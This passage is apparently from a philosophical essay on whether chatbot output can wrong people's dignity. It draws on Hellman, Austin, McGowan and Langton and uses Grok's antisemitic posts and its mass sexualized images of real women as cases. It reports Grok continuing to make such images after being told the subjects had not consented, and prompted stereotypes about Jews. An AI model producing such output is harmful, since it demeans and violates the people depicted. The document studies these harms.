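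Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition is itself a source of error, because people pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral and political commitments affect what they take the facts to be. A false belief is still an error when it comes from such a commitment, and Sunstein wrote that "Democracies respond to people's values, but not their errors." Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, maintained that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing culturally rooted fears. They conceded, however, that they had gone too far if they had seemed to demand respect for every such fear, however mistaken.

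Kahan and others later tested how values affect reasoning. They showed some people a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream had worked. The table was hard to interpret, and fewer than half got it right, though people who were good with numbers did better. Other people saw a table about whether gun control had reduced crime. Liberals who were good with numbers usually got it right when the table showed that gun control worked, but being good with numbers helped them very little when it showed the opposite. The pattern was reversed for conservatives, so people apparently used their skill mainly when the answer suited them.

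The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?* reviews ten years of such studies and argues that cultural cognition cannot be mere hasty thinking, since the most careful reasoners are often the most polarized. Cultural cognition can even make sense for each individual, because one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and relatives about it may lose their support. This counts against Sunstein's diagnosis, though conclusions reached by careful reasoning can still be false.

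People on both sides of the chatbot dispute could let their values affect how strictly they judge evidence. Someone who cares about equal standing may accept a report of a racist chatbot without checking it, and so overestimate how common such output is. Someone who finds complaints about slurs tiresome may dismiss sound reports. A specialist who has spent a career on catastrophic risk may check a study of stereotypes more strictly than a forecast of disaster.

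A single concern can contain both a value and an error. Correcting parents who overestimate the risk of kidnapping gives them no reason to love their children less. Some people separate the value from the estimate. According to research that Bostrom cites, when choosing models of how harm rises with exposure, women and younger scientists endorsed more cautious ones for policy than for science. They could accept one estimate as the better science and still want the law to allow a wider margin of safety.

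### Three tests for error

The most direct way to check whether a concern rests on a mistaken risk estimate is to tell people how often demeaning output actually occurs and see whether they worry less. If they do, a value may still lie behind the concern, as with the tenants' representative who gives way to the engineer but still cares about insults. Concern may also persist without reflecting a different value, because people disbelieve the figure or find a new justification for a feeling they already had. Even a trusted source may not persuade them. Margolis noted that polls showed high trust in doctors and scientists, yet reassuring reports from panels of them had little effect on the most disputed risks.

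Researchers would also need an accurate figure to give people for how often a chatbot demeans someone. That rate depends on the model, what users ask of it and its instructions at the time, and for Grok it jumped overnight.

Another test is to make the trade-off explicit. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin as a carcinogen, the public pressed Congress hard to block the ban. Margolis argues that this happened because people could see for once what they would lose from a precaution. A researcher could similarly ask how many harmless requests people would let a chatbot refuse in order to prevent one slur, or how much money they would divert from work on preventing cyberattacks. If their concern disappeared as soon as they saw that prevention required any sacrifice, it probably wasn't about anything they valued much. Margolis adds that we usually think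 badly of people who demand large sacrifices from others to prevent a trivial infringement of their own rights. Someone who invokes dignity while refusing to consider any trade-off invites the same criticism.

However, people can hold a value without treating it as absolute. Someone who would say a slur to save millions of lives can still think that slurs are wrong. A refusal to trade is also hard to interpret. When economists ask people what they would pay to protect a public good, some answer zero, name an absurd sum or decline to answer. Analysts typically discard these responses. Some of these people may not have thought about the question, while others may have decided after careful thought that money was the wrong measure. Asking people to trade work on slurs for work on cyberattacks also assumes that the two compete.

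One can also check whether people object consistently. People who care about equal standing should object when a chatbot demeans a group they dislike, and when a polite answer assumes the user is stupid. Those who object only to rude words are probably reacting to the offence, and those who object only when their own group is the target are probably just loyal to it.

People disagree about which cases are alike. A person may object more to a slur against Jews than to one against a football club's supporters because of the history of persecution, and that is a principled distinction rather than an inconsistency. But anyone with enough principles to choose from can justify any pattern of reactions. Margolis made this complaint about Covello's list, which had something to suit every taste. Asking people for their principle before they see the cases would help. Consistency still wouldn't show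 that a value is good, since a racist can be consistent.

Neither of the two large surveys published in 2026 applied these tests to chatbot insults. Much of the public's concern would plausibly remain after people's mistaken risk estimates were corrected, but no one can yet say how much.

### Whether such values deserve weight

A value about standing and representation is not necessarily a belief in equality. Some people would object to a chatbot that portrayed a gay couple as an ordinary family. Their objection might survive any correction of the facts, and it also expresses a view about how machines should portray people. Such objections complicate the third premise of the dignity argument, which may look like the safest because Sunstein agrees that democracies should respond to people's values.

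Kahan (2005) argues in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* that people who favor a hierarchical society demand laws against drug use and promiscuous sex less because they fear for public health than because such laws mark gay people and drug users as deviant. Kahan defends the public against the charge of irrationality, but he accepts that governments may sometimes have to resist the public's demands because they are unjust.

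The obvious fix is to give weight only to values compatible with everyone's equal standing, which keeps the objection to antisemitic posts and excludes the objection to the gay couple. But then the objection to the posts gets its weight from equality, and the number of people who share it hardly matters. The posts would be just as wrong if only a handful of people had complained, so a survey showing widespread anger would add little to the case against them.

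Defenders of the public's reaction could accept this and still find a use for public opinion. People demeaned by a chatbot may notice things its developers miss, so their complaints are evidence of where the problem lies. And when several policies are compatible with equality, someone has to choose among them. Kahan observes that experts may know more about the size of a risk but "have no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express.

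Even decent values conflict. Some religious believers feel demeaned by mockery of their faith, while other people think a free society must allow it. Kahan notes that a liberal state is not supposed to take sides between rival visions of how to live. This may be the best argument for Sunstein's program, because the dry language of costs and benefits could keep such disputes out of the law. Kahan admits to being very uncertain about it. One reason for doubt is that this language is less neutral than it sounds. Whoever lists the costs must decide how much an insult counts, and rating slurs as equal to minor injuries favors some values over others.

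Some philosophers question whether a culturally shaped view of risk should count as a value. Suppose a group wants to ban a chemical because it wrongly believes it causes cancer. Officials who refuse the ban do not override the group's values, since the group would not want the ban if it knew the truth. On this view, a democracy should respond to the preferences people would have if they had the facts right. If the group still wants the ban after accepting that the chemical is harmless, its demand must have some other basis, which may be nothing better than a dislike of industry.

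If this is right, a concern that persists after people's mistakes about the risk are corrected can count against that concern as well as for it. Which it does depends on what people can still object to. People who accept that a chemical is harmless have little left to complain about, but people who learn that a chatbot produces fewer slurs than they thought can still object to the slurs it does produce. Whether those slurs wrong anyone is a question about dignity, and the strength of public feeling cannot answer it.

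A further, practical problem is that nobody can observe what people would want if they had the facts right. Cost-benefit analysts try to infer this from what people pay to avoid risks, or from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. But there is no market in which people pay to avoid demeaning chatbot outputs. A better method would probably be to give a panel of ordinary citizens the evidence and let them debate it. Kahan and colleagues favor this kind of deliberation, as do some of their critics.

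A panel would have its own weakness here because demeaning output is often about minorities, who would hold few of the seats. A representative panel of 50 Americans would include about one Jewish member, so people who aren't Jewish would mostly decide how much an antisemitic insult matters.

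## How an affront to dignity differs from hurt feelings

The word "dignity" has several meanings, but the relevant one in the dispute over chatbots is equal standing. A dignitary harm is a wrong done to someone by treating or presenting them as having lower standing than others, whether or not they feel hurt.

### Equal standing, self-esteem and reputation

Self-esteem is what people think of themselves, and it can rise or fall independently of their standing. A confident woman can hear a sexist insult and think no less of herself. A man can feel proud of his work in an office that pays him less because he is Black.

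Reputation is what others think of someone's character and conduct, and people can deserve to lose it. When Grok accused the woman in the screenshot of celebrating children's deaths, it attacked her reputation, because the accusation was about her supposed conduct. The stereotypes about Jews that followed did not depend on what anyone had done. Honor, in its older sense, comes with rank, so a president can claim more of it than a bus driver, even though the two have equal standing. The Turkish court order of July 2025 protected this kind of honor.

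A chatbot could damage people's dignity even though they are equals whatever anyone says about them, because having equal worth is different from having others recognize it. An enslaved person had the same worth as the slaveholder, though law and custom did not recognize it. An insult can't reduce anyone's worth, but it denies that worth, and if enough people go along with the denial, the recognition weakens.

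Recognition also depends on what people expect of each other. A tenant with a foreign name who calls the housing office needs to be able to assume that the staff will hear her out as they would anyone else, and that other tenants would think it wrong if they didn't. Public abuse of people like her makes both harder to assume, even if it doesn't upset her.

Because offence is a feeling, its importance depends on how unpleasant it is, how long it lasts and how easily people could have avoided it, much as with a neighbor's loud music. Someone offended by Grok can mute it, but muting does little to protect the tenant's standing, since her neighbors and the housing staff can still read what it posts.

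### What makes treatment demeaning

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong "when and because it is demeaning". Yun, Wagner and Heilinger apply her theory to language models in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (2024). Many distinctions between people are harmless by this standard. Insurers charge young drivers more, museums give students a discount, and a language model might write about more fictional cat lovers than dog lovers, but none of this marks anyone as inferior.

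For Hellman, treatment is demeaning if it both expresses the idea that some people are worth less than others and comes from someone with enough social power to give that message force. Treatment expresses this idea more readily when it singles people out by a trait with a history of injustice, such as race or gender. If the housing authority's chatbot tells tenants with foreign names that people like them always cheat, it does so on behalf of a landlord that can evict them. The same sentence from a hobbyist's chatbot with three users would be just as contemptuous but would have far less force. Demeaning treatment must be capable of lowering someone's standing, but it doesn't have to succeed.

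This separates Hellman from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who thinks that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off. On his account, a demeaning output that leaves no one worse off is not wrong. Sophia Moreau, another theorist of discrimination, holds that discrimination wrongs people when it denies them roughly the same freedom as others to make their own decisions. A chatbot that steered girls away from engineering could do this without saying anything contemptuous.

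Yun and colleagues test Hellman's theory on Lucy and Bamman's 2021 study of GPT-3, an early language model. Lucy and Bamman prompted the model to generate stories from single sentences that mentioned main characters from 402 contemporary books of English fiction. Female characters appeared more often with family, emotions and body parts, and male ones with politics, war, sports and crime. Adding words about power to the prompt did not remove the pattern for female characters. Yun and colleagues conclude that the stories demean women, because people have long treated women as bodies to look at and denied them power.

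This conclusion is open to dispute. A story about a family is not degrading, and anyone who thinks it is may be assuming that family life is worth less than politics or war. A better argument is that the stories are demeaning as a pattern. One story about a mother implies nothing about women in general, but thousands in which women rarely run anything do suggest that women are less fit to be in charge. Stereotyping output is therefore demeaning only in bulk, which no single user of the chatbot would see.

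Accuracy is not a sufficient test either. Some researchers measure bias by comparing a model's output with official statistics. A Norwegian study, for example, found that models treated occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women as male-dominated. Correcting that error would make the models more accurate, but a model can match the statistics perfectly and still repeat an injustice that produced them. Yun and colleagues note that a model could also make the world look fairer than it is by hiding existing inequality, but they think the risk of perpetuating the inequality is greater.

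The second condition, power, is harder to apply to language models. Yun and colleagues argue that the models have it because organizations use them to collect debts, keep people company and assist armies. But wide use does not give a model power in every setting. A debt collector's chatbot has power over the debtor, while a chatbot that writes bedtime stories has little power over anyone, except through the number of children who hear its stories. At one point, Yun and colleagues describe this condition as the power to turn bias into real harm. If that is what it means, the theory does not require actual harm but still depends on possible harm.

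### Intention and a rule for annotators

Hellman sets aside what the speaker intended, but many people would say that disrespect lies in how someone decides what to do. On this view, a landlord who gives a tenant's interests less weight because of the tenant's name disrespects the tenant, even in a courteous letter. A foreigner who repeats a slur without knowing what it means does not disrespect anyone.

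The two views usually agree about human speakers, since most people who say demeaning things mean them, but they differ when the speaker is a machine. By Hellman's test, Grok's antisemitic posts were demeaning because of what they meant and how many people they could reach. Under a view based on decisions, someone must have made the relevant decision. People dispute whether a chatbot can make decisions, so the obvious candidates are the engineers who told Grok not to fear offending people. But xAI said they restored some old instructions by accident, which sounds more like carelessness than contempt.

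*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several written guides for recognizing hateful text. One of them, which the paper adapts from guidelines that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2018 for labeling social media posts, defines an "assault on human dignity". A text qualifies if it asserts or implies that a group is inferior in intelligence, genetics or some other human quality, compares the group to something subhuman, uses slurs with intent to harm, or stirs up hatred through a stereotype or a historical reference. The annotator must be able to assess the speaker's intent with confidence.

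The guide distinguishes offence from violations of dignity much as the philosophers do. Under its definition, vulgar language violates dignity only when it presents a group as less than others, so a chatbot that swears about the weather is merely crude. Slurs count only if someone uses them "in a manner intended to wound", which excludes casual use among friends.

That test makes sense for a person's post, because their other posts may show what they meant. To apply it to a chatbot, annotators must judge the intent of a "system". Often their best clue is the user's request, which shows what the user wanted. An annotator who thinks machines have no intentions could rate every slur a chatbot produces as acceptable.

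An expert on hateful content spent about 15 hours evaluating this guide and two others drafted by OpenAI's o3 model. The expert gave the adapted guide 1 out of 5 on each of three criteria: clarity, ease of use for annotators, and how finely it distinguished cases. The AI-drafted guides also scored 1 for clarity but slightly higher on the other two. These scores are one person's opinion, and that person co-authored the paper. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that they adapted Kennedy's guidelines to a format the guidelines were never written for.

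One of the AI-drafted guides has a rule that suits machines better. It flags a stereotype or slur that the model presents as fact when it is neither requested nor relevant, such as a slander about Jews in an answer about cooking. An annotator can apply the rule by comparing the answer with the question, without a theory of what goes on inside the model. The rule doesn't cover the same slander when a user asks for it, but other rules in the guide would.

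Critics of theories like Hellman's say that social meaning is too contested to guide anyone, and differences between the labeling guides give them some support. The guide adapted from Kennedy's guidelines protects groups defined by ideology or party, so an insult to communists could count as an assault on their dignity. The AI-drafted guides don't list such groups. Agarwal and colleagues also labeled the same texts under different guides. Knowing the labels from the adapted guide removed only a little over a third of the uncertainty about the labels from one of the AI-drafted guides. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a text can violate both guides but fall into a different category in each.

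All three guides condemn presenting a group of people as less than human. Disagreement about hard cases does not make the easy ones uncertain, and courts manage with terms such as "reasonable care" whose limits are just as unclear. But the objection does show how much power the writer of a guide has. The writer has to decide whether contempt for communists should be treated like contempt for Jews, and annotators will then apply that decision to everyone's conversations.

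### Legal wrongs without loss

Courts have long accepted that a person can suffer a wrong without losing money or getting injured. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who spits in another person's face commits battery, and the victim can sue without a bruise or lost wages. Lawyers call such claims dignitary torts. If the victim suffered no loss, the court can award a token sum to mark the violation of a right.

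This gives the dignity argument some support, but most of these claims protect one identifiable person. An individual Jew generally has no defamation claim in a common-law court over a slander against all Jews. Judges may also compensate victims for distress, so a large award doesn't necessarily reflect lost standing.

Some countries go further and forbid public abuse or Holocaust denial even when it names no individual. Defenders of free speech object that officials decide what counts as abuse and can end up protecting a ruler's own honor, as in the Turkish order. They also doubt that a few hateful posts lower anyone's standing where courts, schools and employers firmly treat people as equals. Finally, they argue that a state fails to treat adults as equals when it tells them what they may say about their neighbors.

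The objection about officials is a good reason to keep the laws narrow, but it doesn't settle whether the speech wrongs anyone. The doubt about lost standing is partly a factual question, and it is weaker when an institution itself demeans people, as with the housing authority's chatbot. The last objection is the weakest here. If xAI stops its own product from praising Hitler, users can still say what they like about him. The objection is stronger when a government orders the change, because users then lose access to something they may want to read.

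### Four cases

If a student asks what hostile newspapers called Jews in the 1930s and the chatbot quotes a slur, the student may feel disgusted and offended. But the chatbot is reporting other people's contempt, and nothing in the lesson presents Jews as inferior. One of the AI-drafted guides gives an article that lists historical slurs for study as its example of acceptable use. But the same guide also lists "quotation without condemnation" as a cover for hate, so a list without comment could be judged acceptable or hateful. A good teacher would quote no more than the lesson needs and might warn the class first, which is a sensible response to offence even where no one's dignity is at stake.

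In the second case, a man asks for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot remarks that people from his country never learn grammar. He laughs and sends a screenshot to his friends. He feels no offence, his self-esteem is intact, and if he gets the job he is no worse off. There is nothing wrong with the remark on Lippert-Rasmussen's account, but there is on Hellman's, because it ranks him below other applicants whatever he thinks of it.

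It would be presumptuous to tell this man that he has suffered a grave wrong. He can forgive the remark or decide that it doesn't matter, and his attitude is a reason to think the wrong is small. But he cannot make that decision for everyone else from his country, and his laughter may only mean that he is used to such remarks. Friends who agree to insult each other are not claiming to be superior, and the chatbot's remark could have been just as harmless if he had asked it to make fun of him.

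The third case is a demeaning text that no member of the group sees, so none can take offence. For example, a manager asks a chatbot for hiring advice, and it replies that Roma applicants tend to steal. The reply may still lower Roma people's standing more than an insult shouted in the street would, because the manager decides whether to interview them.

If the manager deletes the reply unread, it is hard to say that anyone's standing has been affected. Hellman's test depends on a message's capacity to lower someone's standing rather than on its effect, so the text could still fail it, but an unread message has very little of that capacity. The remaining concern is the model's tendency to give that answer, because if it gives the same reply to ten thousand other managers, some of them will read it.

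British law treats the private version of this case differently from the public one. When a user posts a chatbot's text on a social network, the Online Safety Act regulates it exactly like a person's post, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. A chatbot can fall outside the act if it talks only to one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. The act might therefore not cover the hiring advice in a private chat, even though it would cover the same words on X. That distinction makes sense for protecting the public from offensive material, but less for protecting the standing of Roma applicants.

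In the fourth case, users who sign themselves Thomas get a correct answer with a friendly greeting and an offer of more help, while users called Mohammed get only the answer. Nobody is offended, because nobody sees both replies. But coolness toward Muslim names fits a familiar pattern of treating Muslims as less welcome. A chatbot that was slightly cooler to people whose names begin with K would be odd but would demean no one, because there is no such pattern of treating them as inferior.

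A missing greeting less clearly implies that anyone is inferior. Brevity is a courtesy in some settings, and a chatbot might be imitating the formal style it associates with a language or region. Researchers could test whether it greets some users and not others by sending identical questions under different names. People could still disagree about what the difference means, so the objection about contested meaning is hardest to answer in this case.

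Under a test based on intent, the cooler tone isn't disrespectful at first, because nobody chose it. Once the developer's staff learn of the difference, they have to decide whether to fix it. If they leave it in place for users named Mohammed when they would have fixed it within a week for users named Thomas, they are giving one group's interests less weight, and the tone becomes disrespectful by that test too.

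### Sexualized images of real people

The fifth case actually happened, on a vast scale. In December 2025, Grok users discovered how easily it would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualized images. On January 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), people were making the images without the subjects' knowledge or consent and using them to harass public figures and ordinary women. Some of the images showed children, which is a separate and graver crime, but the case here concerns adults.

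Counts of the images vary. The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a *New York Times* report that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them (about 1.8 million) were sexualized images of women. According to Computer Weekly, the group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

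A woman who never learns that such an image of her exists feels no distress, and she may lose neither money nor work. Yet almost everyone would say the person who requested it has wronged her. Bonta's demands concerning adults follow the same logic. They forbid creating or publishing sexually explicit material of a person who did not consent, with no mention of distress or financial loss. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a wrong without hurt feelings.

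But dignity may not explain the wrong. Some philosophers think that appeals to dignity add nothing to respect for autonomy, meaning people's right to decide for themselves. In *Grok stories*, Masnick and Bode recount that Musk had Grok edit his own face into a joke picture of the same general kind and called the result "perfect". Nobody thinks Musk wronged himself. If the same treatment is harmless with consent and wrong without it, the wrong seems to consist entirely in the violation of consent.

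Autonomy explains why each woman in these images has a complaint. It explains less well why it matters that four in five of the people shown were women, since a man's refusal counts as much as a woman's. Hellman's theory can explain this, because the images repeat an old habit of treating women as bodies for others to look at. Autonomy also doesn't explain what is wrong with the hiring advice about Roma applicants, at least until a manager acts on it, because the chatbot hasn't overridden anyone's choice. It doesn't explain what is wrong with a chatbot mocking a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer make decisions, either.

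In this dispute, dignity means respect for persons as equals. A skeptic could reply that respect for persons covers the cases of the patient and the Roma applicants without mentioning dignity. That may be right, but the remaining disagreement is mostly about which word to use.

The episode also shows how hard it can be to say who demeaned the victims. The users made the requests, and xAI's terms of service forbade "undressing or nudifying real persons". Masnick and Bode report that in July 2026 the company sued one of its users over images he had made, arguing that he had broken those terms and should bear the cost of his victims' lawsuits against xAI.

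State prosecutors put more of the blame on the company. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to win users and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, so that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". No court has ruled on this. If it is true, the images were disrespectful on either view of disrespect, because their meaning was demeaning and people at the company had decided that growth mattered more than what the women in the photographs would have wanted.

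Other proceedings were still open in autumn 2026. Ofcom, the British regulator, had begun deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). British MP Jess Asato had asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards against sexualized images of her, as Stanciuc reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

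The News International also cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept producing sexualized images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented. A human illustrator who carried on after being told this would clearly be showing contempt for the people depicted, but it is much less clear what Grok's behavior showed.

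## Whether a chatbot can demean anyone

Many people would deny that Grok's behavior could show contempt. Human speakers demean others because of the opinions they hold, but a language model, on this view, has no opinion of Jews or of tenants with foreign names. It continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely, so a slur from a chatbot is closer to noise than to an insult. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* accepts much of this. It treats an insult as an intentional act and calls what a model produces "an insult by statistical association rather than by deliberate offense".

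If the objection is right, a chatbot's words can upset people without anyone having treated them as inferior. Whether it is right depends on what people do when they speak.

### Saying something and doing something

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use words to act as well as to describe. Someone who says "I promise to cut the lawn on Saturday" is making a promise, not reporting one. Austin's approach, now called speech-act theory, separates the words (the locutionary act) from what the speaker does in saying them (the illocutionary act) and from the results (the perlocutionary effects). When a dinner guest asks "Can you pass the salt?", the words form a question about someone's abilities, but the guest is making a request. The result might be that someone passes the salt, or passes the pepper by mistake.

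Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to language models in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They treat representational harm as a result, which occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy (an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others). Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are three kinds of illocutionary act that have this result.

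A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and treats the trait they supposedly share as a mark of genuine membership. For example, "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine man is not quite properly gay. The trait can be flattering, so saying that Asian students are naturally good at mathematics would also be stereotyping.

A demeaning act also sets a group apart in a way that disempowers its members, but it does not make the group's trait a test of who belongs. A milder example is asking why some group is always whining, which likens its members to children. An erasing act ignores differences that matter to people, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

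"Demeaning" covers more here than in ordinary speech. It includes saying that a group is "so brave in the face of so much adversity", because the compliment reduces people to one admirable trait. Many people who object to slurs would see nothing wrong with such a compliment.

Merely mentioning a group is not enough for any of the three. A question about where the local gay community likes to meet brings a hierarchy to mind but doesn't reinforce it, whereas "Gay people don't belong here" does.

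The scheme's weak point is entrenchment. Corvi and colleagues call it a real-world impact, but they also say it happens at the moment the system generates the output. If the manager deletes the hiring advice about Roma applicants unread, and nobody else sees it, the advice has hardly entrenched anything. The scheme is therefore better for sorting outputs than for showing that any particular one does harm.

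### Whether the act needs an intention

On the dominant theory of illocutionary acts, a speaker performs such an act by intending to, and the act typically succeeds because the hearer recognizes that intention. McGowan (2022) calls this view intentionalism in *Beyond Speech Acts*. If intentionalism is correct and chatbots have no intentions, they cannot demean anyone, and none of their outputs fall into the three categories.

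Corvi and colleagues agree that these systems have no intentions, but they give up intentionalism and keep the categories. They argue that the meaning of a chatbot's output depends on the human reader, who interprets it using the conventions people use to understand each other. But readers can be wrong. A suspicious user might find an insult in "How can I help you today?" The obvious reply is that the conventions of English rule out that reading, but then the meaning depends mostly on those conventions and less on what a particular reader thinks.

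The first answer to the objection is that an insult's meaning is public. If a shop's new owner fails to notice an old "Whites only" sign in the window, the sign still tells Black customers to stay out, though nobody now intends it to. Hellman's theory of discrimination also holds that whether treatment is wrong depends on what it expresses rather than on what anyone meant.

McGowan, a philosopher at Wellesley College, thinks speech can change what people are permitted to do even when the speaker doesn't intend it to. In her main example, a white stranger approaches an Asian woman in the street, tells her that he lost his job because of "your virus", and orders her to go back where she belongs. McGowan argues that he has probably enacted a rule, even though he isn't trying to, the woman doesn't think he is, and he has no authority to do so.

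Her argument starts with ordinary conversation, where what people can appropriately say depends on what has happened so far. Suppose she and her neighbor are discussing his dog Logan, and she mentions her own dog, Braun. "The dog" now refers to Braun, and anyone who uses it for Logan is mistaken. She has created a small rule without meaning to or having any special rank. Other social activities work the same way. Once a woman mentions the stain on her blouse, for example, it becomes acceptable for others to comment on it.

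The stranger's outburst is also a move in a social activity, and it takes place in a society whose norms already disadvantage people who are not white. McGowan concludes that there is fairly good reason to think the rule it enacts is subordinating. Its power to subordinate comes from those norms rather than from the man.

On this account, Grok's lack of intentions need not matter. When it answered a question about a surname with stereotypes about Jews, it may have made such talk more acceptable in that thread. But McGowan writes about people who take part in a shared practice, and she notes that some things change a conversation without being moves in it. A clap of thunder can end a discussion of picnic plans without contributing to it. A chatbot that takes its turn and answers the question is much more like a participant than thunder is, though this won't persuade someone who thinks that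 only people can participate.

Ugly remarks also probably don't always change the rules. If everyone in the thread ignores or ridicules Grok, they may be no freer to repeat the stereotypes than before.

### Who answers for the words

If meaning is public, a chatbot can produce a demeaning message without feeling contempt. Responsibility for that message might lie with the company that built or deployed the chatbot. In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich compare AI companions to stoplights. A colored light is not speech by itself, but a transportation department uses it to give drivers orders. In the same way, they argue, an app that lets its user adjust a virtual girlfriend from "shy" to "flirty" communicates that controlling a partner is possible and desirable. This argument doesn't require the language model itself to speak, and at least one of them strongly doubts that any AI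 output is speech.

The stoplight comparison works well for features that a company chose, such as the slider, but less well for a single sentence from a chatbot. Nobody at the housing authority decided that its chatbot should insult tenants, but an organization can be responsible for words it did not write. Holdier and Weirich point to American rules on "fleeting expletives", which hold a broadcaster liable when someone swears unexpectedly during a live program. Treating AI developers like broadcasters would make them answerable for failing to prevent the insult, without implying that they share the contempt it expresses. This approach fits the accident that xAI described in July 2025.

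A developer comes closer to being the speaker when its instructions supply the message. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, such as ones about baseball. The Prindle Institute's *Grok, Is This True?* reports that when users asked why, Grok said its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as true. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, someone at the company was speaking through Grok almost as directly as a transportation department speaks through a stoplight.

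*Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* argues that when people deliberately use a model to abuse others, the insult is theirs and the AI is their tool. This applies to the people who asked Grok for vulgar posts about football disasters, but not to the man whom a chatbot insulted when he asked for help with a cover letter. Even when the user is guilty, that doesn't necessarily reduce the company's guilt. Someone who dictates a libel and a newspaper that prints it can both be to blame.

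Another answer comes from Monti (2026), who argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots don't make claims about truth or right and wrong in the way people do, because they lack a human speaker's relations to the world and to other people. Their output carries such claims only because the texts used to train them do. On this view, the contempt in a chatbot's slur is real, but it comes from the people who wrote those texts.

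This explains why people who take offence at a chatbot's output, a reaction *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* defends, need not be confused about machines. But if responsibility belongs to everyone who wrote something contemptuous online, no one in particular has to do anything about it. This answer therefore has to be combined with the first, since developers chose which writing to use and how to filter it.

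A chatbot that quotes old slurs in a history lesson only repeats contempt, but one that states a slander as its own answer comes closer to reviving contempt, because it presents the slander as true today.

The remaining candidate is the chatbot. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, observes that people who treat its output as communication have to describe it in terms that imply commitments and obligations. Speakers are normally responsible for what they assert, and the chatbot seems to be responsible for its own assertions. Löhr sees a dilemma: either chatbots do not speak and people are fundamentally mistaken about their output, or the notion of responsibility has to become broader.

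The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a system without a mind can count as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts with some autonomy and adapts. Today's AI agents, which work for hours without supervision, fit that description better than the chatbots of a few years ago. But calling Grok a moral agent in this sense would not show that it feels contempt, and it should not let xAI avoid blame.

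### Whether a chatbot has enough authority

Even a human speaker cannot always lower someone's standing. Rae Langton, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 1993 that some speech is itself an act of subordination, as well as a cause of it. In the account of her argument in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a "Whites only" sign ranks Black people as inferior and makes discrimination by white people seem legitimate. Other speech, such as a law that takes away Black people's vote, deprives them of important powers. But ranking people requires authority. A tennis umpire who calls "fault" makes the serve a fault, but a passerby who shouts the same word does not.

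In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Langton gives the example of *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper in Nazi Germany. She says it mattered that the paper was influential and seemed to have the government's official backing.

Losing a power is a less obvious harm than being insulted. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, builds on H. L. A. Hart's distinction between laws that tell people what to do and laws that enable them to do things, such as marry or make a will. Before Britain introduced same-sex marriage in 2013–14, two men who held a wedding would not have been married, whatever they said at the ceremony. Langton thinks social rules can similarly take away powers of speech. For example, if housing staff believed a chatbot's claim that people with foreign names always cheat, a tenant with a foreign name could still report a broken boiler,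 but the staff might no longer count her word as evidence that it was broken.

Chatbots have no official authority over anyone's status unless an institution gives it to them. But *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton, 2015) describes weaker kinds of authority. In a group that cannot decide where to eat, someone may start organizing the evening and become the leader if no one objects. A quack doctor has no expertise, but when the crowd starts to believe him, he gains credibility and with it the power to tell people what to take. A father who tells his crying son that "Boys don't cry" relies on a social practice instead of his own position, which Langton calls outsourcing authority.

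The last two kinds fit chatbots well. People ask them about medicine, law and work, and often believe the answers. A chatbot that says women prefer caring jobs also seems to report how things are, much as the father does. Holdier and Weirich suggest that wide use alone may give a system authority, citing Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that by 2020 had more than 660 million users and had taken part in over 10 billion conversations. But a program that everyone treated as a joke could be just as popular, so wide use doesn't show that people believe what a chatbot says.

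If authority depends on credibility, the calmest output may have the most authority. A chatbot that calls itself "MechaHitler" gives readers an obvious reason to distrust it. A manager who asks a chatbot for hiring tips because its advice seems worth having, and reads that Roma applicants tend to steal, has no such warning. On Langton's account, then, a calmly stated stereotype may lower people's standing more than the slurs that make the news. McGowan's account gives slurs more weight, because it doesn't require the speaker to have authority.

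### Private and public output

Grok's replies on X were visible to anyone, but most chatbot conversations have only one human participant. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's case against hate speech concerns people's assurance that others around them will treat them as equals. A poster on a street corner weakens this assurance because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too. A single private reply cannot weaken it in this way. McGowan's mechanism would also affect fewer people in a private chat, since the rules that a remark creates apply to the conversation or encounter in which someone makes it.

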